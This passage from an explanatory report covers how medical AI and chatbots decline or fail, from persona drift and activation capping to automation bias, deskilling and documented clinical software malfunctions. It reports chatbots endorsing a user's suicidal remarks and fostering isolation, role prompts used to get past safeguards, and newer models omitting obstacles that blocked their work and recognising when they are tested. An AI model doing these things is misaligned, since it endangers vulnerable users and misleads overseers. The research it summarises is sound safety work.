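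The same statement describes a separate fault in the filter that blocks harmful content, which sometimes let such content through because it rated the content as less serious than it was. OpenAI planned to adjust the filter's thresholds. A conversation can therefore go wrong because the model writes a worse reply, because the filter fails to block it, or both.

The statement came amid legal action. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that a lawsuit over the suicide of a US teenager alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as the teenager did. The count is weak evidence by itself, because it could include messages that urged the teenager to get help. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI, in its reply to a wrongful death suit involving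 a US teenager, denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Both accounts could be true if ChatGPT failed in the way OpenAI described in August, recommending help early on and giving harmful replies later. OpenAI reports that a California court has since brought a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding.

OpenAI now also gives its models short safety summaries of relevant context to help them detect danger that only becomes clear over time. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The company found no general loss of quality in everyday conversations. Evaluators rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which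 could give the model false information about a person's situation.

### The assistant axis

One possible reason replies get worse is that a model moves away from the character its developers trained it to adopt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the researchers work at the AI company Anthropic.

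As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They used five different instructions for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each instruction. They averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had taken on the role, and separately over answers in which it acted as an ordinary assistant. The assistant axis is the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the roles. A reply's position along this axis indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual character.

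The team then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in those that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, whichever of three other AI models played the user.

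The model's replies depended on what the user said as well as on the length of the conversation. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on itself moved it away from its usual range, while practical questions brought it back. In one conversation, Qwen began by acting as a broker of illegal financial information. After the user asked several ordinary questions, it returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Long conversations may therefore be risky partly because people tend to confide more as they go on.

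In one simulated conversation with a vulnerable user, Qwen encouraged the user's growing isolation and missed a possible reference to suicide. In another, Llama's early replies were cautious, but when the user, who had grown attached to it, spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea.

A model that moves away from its usual character does not always become harmful. The researchers had a model play a role in its first reply, then made a harmful request. The model's position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its rate of harmful answers. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The requests were about things like ransomware, so the results do not measure the risk to people in distress.

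Lu and colleagues propose a fix called activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far along the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the assistant axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. The researchers applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, which is close to the assistant's average.

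Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% when prompts used a role to get around a model's safeguards. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones. When they replayed the two conversations with vulnerable users, the capped models still offered support but suggested contact with other people, and Llama identified the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

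The replays used the original user's messages word for word, whereas a real person would have responded to the better replies. No real patients or users took part. The three models were smaller than leading commercial ones and did not use extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to current products. Capping requires access to a model's activations. A clinic that rents a model over the internet normally lacks that access, so the supplier would have to apply the cap.

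### Comparing versions on crisis advice

Newer models generally handle a crisis better than older ones. The table shows three comparisons by OpenAI and one by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. The October 2025 figures come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Comparison | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI | Over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies |
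| ChatGPT's default model before and after its October 2025 update | OpenAI | 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour |
| GPT-5.5 Instant without and with safety summaries | OpenAI | Safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% |
| GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 against the newest models, August 2026 | Transluce | Share of simulated conversations in which the model reinforced delusions or mania fell from 69–82% to 2–36% |

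OpenAI's figures are relative changes, so readers cannot tell from them how many poor responses remain. A fall of 65% could be from 20 poor responses in 100 to 7, or from 2 in 100 to fewer than 1.

Transluce's study is more informative because it is independent and used the same simulated users for every model. It covered 77 versions and configurations of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated people who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the transcripts for 14 kinds of behaviour defined with clinical experts. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, and they more often helped people to find human support. But their rates of reinforcing delusions ranged from 2% to 36%, so an operator that switched from the best of them to the worst would put its users at much greater risk of having a delusion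 reinforced.

The remaining failures tend to occur when a request looks like an ordinary task. Many current models will still help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the details suggest that the user is at risk. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios (*Study*, 2026) that models are not good at detecting this risk. October Health offers AI companions for mental health and says it retests them after every update or change of prompt. It similarly found that its companions referred users to a professional less reliably when the signs of illness were subtle.

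Transluce designed many of its simulated people as difficult cases, so its percentages are not rates among real users. It could test the older models only through the developer interface, where they may have behaved differently from the consumer versions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access, but it has published its transcripts so that others can check the scores.

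Most tests of this kind concentrate on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, developed with more than 80 mental health professionals, that also covers everyday matters such as stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report on an October update, includes this test, a test of general health advice and a test with simulated users. These tests would have been useful in April 2025, but even routine tests can give wrong results. OpenAI had to correct the health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because a setting was wrong. An operator comparing versions with the original scores could have mistaken the test error for a change in the model.

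### Better overall, worse in places

An update that improves a model in most respects can still make particular behaviours worse. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced two models that were better at professional work, coding and using a computer. They scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

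OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding product, by adding instructions. Another company that built a product on the same models would need to write and test its own instructions. The tests did not involve health care, but the same fault could matter there. If a chatbot failed to open a patient's medication list and then answered a question about drug interactions without mentioning the failure, the patient would have no reason to doubt the answer.

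OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists further setbacks, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new models were at first easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that if a model is more aware of tests but scores about the same, that should count as a decline. The scores alone can't show this, but the argument is a good reason for caution, because a comparison between versions may miss a real deterioration if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

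### When a companion changes or disappears

Some people use a chatbot as a friend or partner, and a change that improves its safety can still distress them. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that many users felt their companion had become someone else. This feeling predicted both mourning and a lower opinion of the new version. In further experiments, users expected to mourn losing a companion more than losing various other products.

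*Deletion, departure, death*, a 2024 paper by Jaime Banks, reports a survey of a few dozen users of Soulmate, a companion app that was about to close. Some were indifferent and others described deep grief. Some planned to recreate their companion on another app.

Changes to general-purpose chatbots can provoke the same response. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost something they valued. The company restored the old model for paying customers within days, but has since withdrawn it from the app again.

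This evidence shows that the distress is real for some people, but not how common it is or how long it lasts. People who post about a loss or answer a survey about it are likely to be more upset than those who move on. Neither study compared users' health over time with that of similar people who kept their companion, so neither can show whether losing one causes depression or other illness. Some users may also have been lonely or unwell before the change.

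Keeping the old model can also harm users. GPT-4o was among the models that reinforced delusions or mania in at least 69% of Transluce's simulated conversations, and OpenAI had acknowledged that the model sometimes missed signs of emotional dependency. The people most upset by its removal may therefore include some of those it served worst. Models can also deepen users' attachment. In the conversation with the isolated user, Qwen's replies included "I will be with you forever", a promise that can't be kept if the supplier retires the model.

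## How a wrong output becomes an injury

A declining model injures a patient only if it produces a wrong score, the score affects a decision, nobody corrects the decision, and the decision leaves the patient worse off.

| Premise | What would break the chain |
|---|---|
| The model makes more errors | The illness has become rarer, or the scores are too high but still pick out the same patients |
| The errors change decisions | Staff ignore the model or have already made up their minds |
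| Nobody catches the errors in time | A nurse, a second reader or a later test finds the missed patient |
| The changed decisions make outcomes worse | The delay is short, the illness is slow or treatment would not have helped |

Drift does not always increase the number of missed patients. The CAN score missed fewer veterans in 2020 than in 2016 because fewer veterans were admitted to hospital or died.

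Whether an increase in errors leaves patients worse off also depends on the comparison. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening in the MASAI trial detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists. AI-supported screening could therefore lose six percentage points of sensitivity and still find as many cancers as two radiologists. The decline would still harm some women, because the service would miss cancers that it would have found before.

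### An illustrative calculation

At the hospital with 10,000 patients, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% meant that the model missed 100 more people who were about to deteriorate. Suppose staff fail to spot 30% of them unaided, and the delay harms 10% of those:

100 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 people harmed

The 30% and 10% are illustrative and do not come from any study. Doubling either rate doubles the result. The calculation assumes that staff would have acted on every alert the model no longer sends. If they would have ignored half of those alerts, the decline would harm 1.5 people on average.

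When staff rely on the model more, they check less carefully themselves, and the 30% rises. The higher percentage also applies to the 100 patients the model was already missing before it declined.

| Missed patients whom staff also fail to spot | Harmed before the decline (100 missed) | Harmed after it (200 missed) | Harmed because of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 60% | 6 | 12 | 6 |
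| 90% | 9 | 18 | 9 |

If reliance grows while the model is getting worse, the two effects multiply. If a hospital's reliance rose from 30% with the good model to 60% with the worse one, the number of people harmed would rise from 3 to 12, although the number of missed patients had only doubled. The bottom row may be closest to a chatbot that advises people at home, since only the user is there to notice a mistake.

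### Wrong advice changes decisions

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

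| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The results compare correct advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, adds that the system was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice. Even so, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

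Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries. When the AI marked a bulge that was not there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

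Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how a systematically wrong model affects clinicians' diagnoses. They showed 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, clinicians would be less accurate with AI than without it if more than about one in five predictions came from the biased model.

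Half the clinicians also saw a heat map explaining which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. With the biased model, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline. That was about 2 points better than without the heat map, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,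 compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, these doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same mix of three sound and three faulty recommendations. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. If ChatGPT became less accurate after the test, the accuracy figure would be misleading. The traffic-light ratings might still give a warning, provided the other models did not make the same mistake.

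### When the sources seem to agree

Many medical chatbots now cite sources so doctors can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such chatbot, CORA, with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could then change their own.

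Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source supported it.

These numbers are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support and to switch. The result is still a concern for drift, because if treatment guidelines change and a chatbot's library is not updated, its outdated answer will come with a real source that appears to confirm it.

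Most of these experiments used written cases or stored images, and no patient's care depended on the answers. They also tested wrong advice more often than missing advice. When a ward model fails to raise an alert, the nurse has no advice to accept or reject, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

The measured rate of automation bias also depends on what researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong AI advice led them to reverse a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. The 560 assessments include those with good advice, so this rate is not comparable with the mammography figures. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

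### Correct advice often goes unused

If staff disregard a model, its decline can't harm their patients, but they also lose the benefit of its correct output. There is good evidence that staff do disregard correct output. Even in the CORA study, physicians who started with a wrong answer still ended with a wrong answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was right.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in the trial, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Doctors who had access to GPT-4 often did not use its better answers.

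The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial shows the same thing in routine care. When a radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The table uses figures from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found |
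|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |

The AI's flags led to a third as many recalls but twice as many detected cancers. Radiologists may therefore have dismissed some correct flags, though perhaps not out of distrust. In their journal article, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers acknowledge that the AI may flag signs that are harder for a person to see. Only follow-up can show how many of the 1,800 women the AI flagged who were not recalled had cancer.

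Doctors may also use a tool without copying its output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which a chatbot assisted some consultations. When the researchers tried to identify those consultations from the doctors' notes, they did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though a comparison of whole groups could miss a few cases of a doctor adopting a serious error.

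AI errors therefore change decisions often enough to matter, but the strength of the effect varies a great deal. It seems to be stronger when staff are inexperienced, when sources appear to support the output, and after a run of correct answers.

### Reliance grows while a model works well

Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build the radiologists' trust. Radiologists come to trust a good model in the same way over months. The inexperienced radiologists in the study came to rate the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. In Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, the researchers worry that radiologists who trust a system will "start mindlessly following" its results.

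Doctors who rely more on a good model are partly making sensible use of their time. At the 10,000-patient hospital, so few unflagged patients deteriorate that a doctor who re-examined them all would rarely find anything. The share of these patients who deteriorate roughly doubles when the model's sensitivity falls to 60%, but a doctor who had stopped checking them by then would not find out.

Effort and attention also affect whether people correct wrong outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes overreliance to where people direct their attention. Busy staff will pay the least attention to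 the tool that has given them no trouble.

This makes a later decline more dangerous than the same error rate on the first day. New users expect mistakes and look for them, while long-term users have learned that looking is a waste of time. Staff may lose trust if the model starts to raise many false alarms, but they get no such warning when it misses more cases. These experiments kept the rate of wrong advice fixed or changed it only once, so it is uncertain how quickly clinicians adjust to gradual decline.

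### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Staff can catch a model's mistakes only if they can still do the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether endoscopists at four centres in Poland had lost this ability. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used the tool on some dates and not on others, and the main analysis covered only colonoscopies done without it.

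In the three months before the tool was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused the drop:

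- The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. In comments to Science Media Centre UK, which Science Media Centre Spain reproduced in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less for that reason.
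- Patients in the two periods differed in sex and in the use of sedation. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some of the effect of such differences probably remains after the statistical adjustment. She also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.
- Osmani questions whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

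Another reason is that doctors in the study who used the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done without it in the first. Something that affected all examinations, such as the heavier workload, would explain both results. A loss of vigilance would also explain both, but only if it were large enough to cancel the AI's benefit.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that when a tool reliably does one part of a task, doctors may move their attention to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. Replying to them and other critics, the Polish team described its work as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive answer.

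A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after, with no significant difference after adjustment. Some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

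Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once the tool is gone. Such fading would not help much in a sudden malfunction. If a tool silently stops marking polyps, the doctors will be in the same position as the Polish ones, still used to its help. If it only gets worse, they will keep expecting its help and may never regain the habit of working without it.

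### When a delay does harm

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. The estimate includes errors from all causes and doesn't measure how often those caused by a declining model harm patients.

The 10% in the calculation is also the hardest rate to measure, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared with earlier treatment. It must vary widely between uses. A few hours can matter in sepsis, while most adenomas grow slowly and a later examination may find them. Advanced adenomas carry a higher risk of cancer. In the Polish study, doctors found an average of 0.062 of these per examination before the AI tool was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. Even if AI reduced detection, doctors may have missed mostly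 less dangerous growths. The study was too small and too short to show whether more patients would develop cancer.

### False alarms

A model that misses no one can still harm people through false alarms. These can lead to unnecessary treatment, and they take up staff time. They can also cause alert fatigue, in which staff who have seen too many false alarms stop responding to correct alarms.

A wrong output harms patients most directly when it leads to unneeded treatment. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI in colonoscopy, reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, most of which would never have become cancer. Each removal brings some expense and worry for no benefit. The consequences are worse when a false alarm leads to surgery, as it can with ADNEX.

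Suppose that in the 10,000-patient hospital, again with invented rates, the false positive rate doubles from 10% to 20% while sensitivity stays at 80%. False alarms rise from 950 to 1,900. If each takes ten minutes to check, staff spend about 317 hours on them instead of 158, which leaves less time for other patients, including those the model missed.

Suppose also that staff used to act on 90% of alerts and now act on only 45%. They would now act on 180 of the 400 correct alerts, down from 360. For patients, this is as bad as halving the model's sensitivity, but a test of the model itself would show no loss of sensitivity. If alerts become less reliable because an illness is temporarily rare, staff may still be ignoring them when the illness becomes common again.

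*Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using automation, but the size of this effect in hospitals is harder to establish. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts, but that figure does not show that false alarms were the reason. False alarms do not always have this effect. Most TREWS alerts were false when judged by the records, but staff still evaluated the great majority of the alerts, perhaps because they did not interrupt anyone and so were easier to tolerate.

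### When one group bears the errors

Ji and colleagues found that outdated models were often much worse for some patients than they were on average. Suppose that 50 of the 500 people who deteriorate at the hospital belong to one group, such as patients from a newly added clinic. The model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% for this group but stays at 80% for everyone else. Overall sensitivity drops only to 76%, which could be mistaken for chance variation, but the number of missed patients in the group rises from 10 to 30.

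At the illustrative rates of 30% and 10%, the 20 extra misses would harm 0.6 people on average, or six people across ten such hospitals. Because the misses all fall on one group, its members' risk of harm rises by 1.2 percentage points, while other patients' risk stays the same. If the misses were spread evenly across all deteriorating patients, each patient's risk would rise by 0.12 points.

The real difference could be larger, because staff may also be less likely to catch errors in that group. At the TREWS hospitals, staff were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when a patient lacked the key symptoms of sepsis. If a model starts to miss patients with unusual symptoms, those are also the patients staff find hardest to recognise.

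Clinicians may not notice a model's bias even when the screen shows signs of it. One of the models in the study by Jabbour and colleagues predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that the heat maps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density, and that this did not restore clinicians' accuracy. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn that women are at lower risk. The doctors who are supposed to catch this mistake may make it themselves, since the model learned it from doctors' diagnoses.

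## Documented cases of harm

There seems to be no published case in which investigators traced a particular patient's injury to drift. Most well-documented failures are malfunctions, and even for these the evidence usually does not prove that a wrong output damaged someone's health. Some of the cases below involve simple formulas or rules instead of AI, but they are relevant because such tools depend on the same patient records and data feeds as AI models and can fail in the same ways.

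| Case | Kind of failure | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips heart monitoring | Malfunction | Two years | Philips identified it |
| QRISK2 heart risk score | Malfunction | About seven years | The software supplier found coding errors |
| Alerts at a Boston hospital | Malfunction | From days to over three years | Complaints, a chance demonstration and a review of alert counts |
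| Penn Medicine cancer model | Drift | Sustained during the pandemic | Routine check |
| Arkansas home care formula | Alleged underperformance | Over two years | Disabled people lost hours of care |
| TruDi surgical navigation | Unproven | Reports since late 2021 | Incident reports and lawsuits |

### Irregular heartbeats that nobody reviewed

Doctors prescribe mobile heart monitors, worn outside hospital, to catch irregular rhythms that come and go. Software picks out suspicious events in the electrocardiogram (ECG), and a technician reviews them and tells the doctor about any that matter. From July 2022 to July 2024, the software Philips used for this service did not send some events to a technician. The recall record, FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), attributes this to a configuration problem that left one analysis step switched off.

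Some of the unreviewed events were serious enough that the doctor should have been told, including atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat and ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* cites reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the fault.

In this malfunction, the algorithm identified the rhythms, but its findings never reached anyone who could act on them. A test of the algorithm's accuracy would therefore not have revealed the problem. The FDA lists the cause as "use error", which suggests that a person set up the software incorrectly, but the agency can revise that judgement until the recall ends.

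The link between the fault and the injuries is plausible but unproven. A patient with an irregular heartbeat can have a stroke even if a doctor has diagnosed and treated it. The 111 reports could also be an undercount, since a doctor treating a stroke may not connect it to a heart recording from the previous year. The recall record lists about 130,000 units and 41,282 customers. If each unit represents one monitored patient, there was fewer than one report per 1,000 patients.

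Better evidence could come from reprocessing the recordings. Philips wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, five months after the affected period ended, and offered to do this. The new reports show what the doctor would have learned. If a recording from March contained atrial fibrillation and the patient had a stroke in June, an investigator could ask whether the doctor would have prescribed a blood thinner in between. However, doctors can choose to have all, some or none of their patients' recordings reprocessed. Philips also leaves it to doctors to tell patients, so a patient whose doctor chose none might never find out.

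### Seven years of faulty heart risk scores

QRISK2 is a formula that British GPs used to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. The software company TPP built it into SystmOne, a record system for GP practices. In April 2016 TPP found that SystmOne had been feeding the formula incorrect information, and that scores going back to 2009 might be wrong.

QRISK2 and SystmOne used different sets of medical codes, which had to be matched. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that TPP blamed missing codes and mistakes in the matching. The formula could therefore run without a condition that was in the patient's record. As Geddes explained in *In full*, a letter to GPs from NHS England, scores were correct if the doctor cleared the form and typed in the details by hand. The online version of QRISK2 was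 also unaffected. This was a malfunction in the data feed rather than in the formula.

TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. Some scores were too high and others too low. The error mattered most when it moved a patient across the threshold for statin treatment, which was a ten-year risk of 20% until 2014 and 10% afterwards. TPP said that most errors were too small to change treatment. The UK's medical devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged that the overall risk to affected patients was low.

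A low risk per patient can add up to real harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the errors kept 5,000 people with a 10% ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke off statins for three years. About 150 would have a heart attack or stroke in that time. If statins would have prevented a quarter of these, the fault would have caused nearly 40. Nobody could tell which patients these were, because each would look like any other patient who had a heart attack or stroke despite a fairly low score.

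The review of patients could not establish how many people were harmed either. GPs received new scores based on current records, so a patient's new score could be higher because the original was wrong or because the patient was now several years older. Statins had lowered the cholesterol of patients already taking them, and nobody could tell what their scores would have been without the drug. Geddes advised doctors to explain this uncertainty and let patients decide whether to try stopping the drug. The public record shows that many scores were wrong, but it contains no count of people harmed.

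### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used hundreds of rules to remind doctors about tests and treatments. One rule suggested a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, for at least a year. In February 2013 a researcher tried to demonstrate this reminder to colleagues, and it did not appear. The internal code for the drug had changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, and nobody had updated the rule.

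Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated this failure and three others in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016). They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing the actual count with the count expected from normal periods.

| Reminder | What went wrong | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years |
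| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| Blood-thinning drugs for heart disease | A separate drug classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |
| All reminders | A software upgrade introduced an error | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |

The faults that produced extra alerts drew complaints almost at once. After the upgrade, for example, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy included suggestions for a mammogram and a cervical smear. The two faults that stopped alerts from appearing drew so little attention that they lasted for years, which is consistent with the example of the 10,000-patient hospital.

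The amiodarone fault was especially hard to notice because patients who had started the drug before the change kept the old code and still triggered the reminder. The reminder failed for every patient who started later, but total alerts during the fault were only about 29% lower than expected. The lead rule failed because its new conditions referred to the child's sex and smoking status without specifying values, so no child could meet them. Wright and colleagues found this fault only by plotting the history of all 201 active alerts. By then someone had repaired the rule, again without recording the change, and the team had to restore backup tapes to work out what had happened.

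The malfunctions were clear and their causes well established, but the researchers did not measure harm to patients. One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so the number of people affected was much smaller than the number of missing alerts. Doctors could also order the tests without a reminder. The lead reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working, so many two-year-olds were probably just tested later. But for a child with lead poisoning, a year's delay could mean another year of exposure.

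Other organisations have had similar malfunctions. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey, 27 had seen at least one at their organisation. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six had found any by reviewing reports of how the alerts were performing. The respondents came from a professional mailing list and may not be typical. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) later described nine similar malfunctions from a range of healthcare organisations, including alerts that failed to appear.

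### A cancer model that flagged fewer patients

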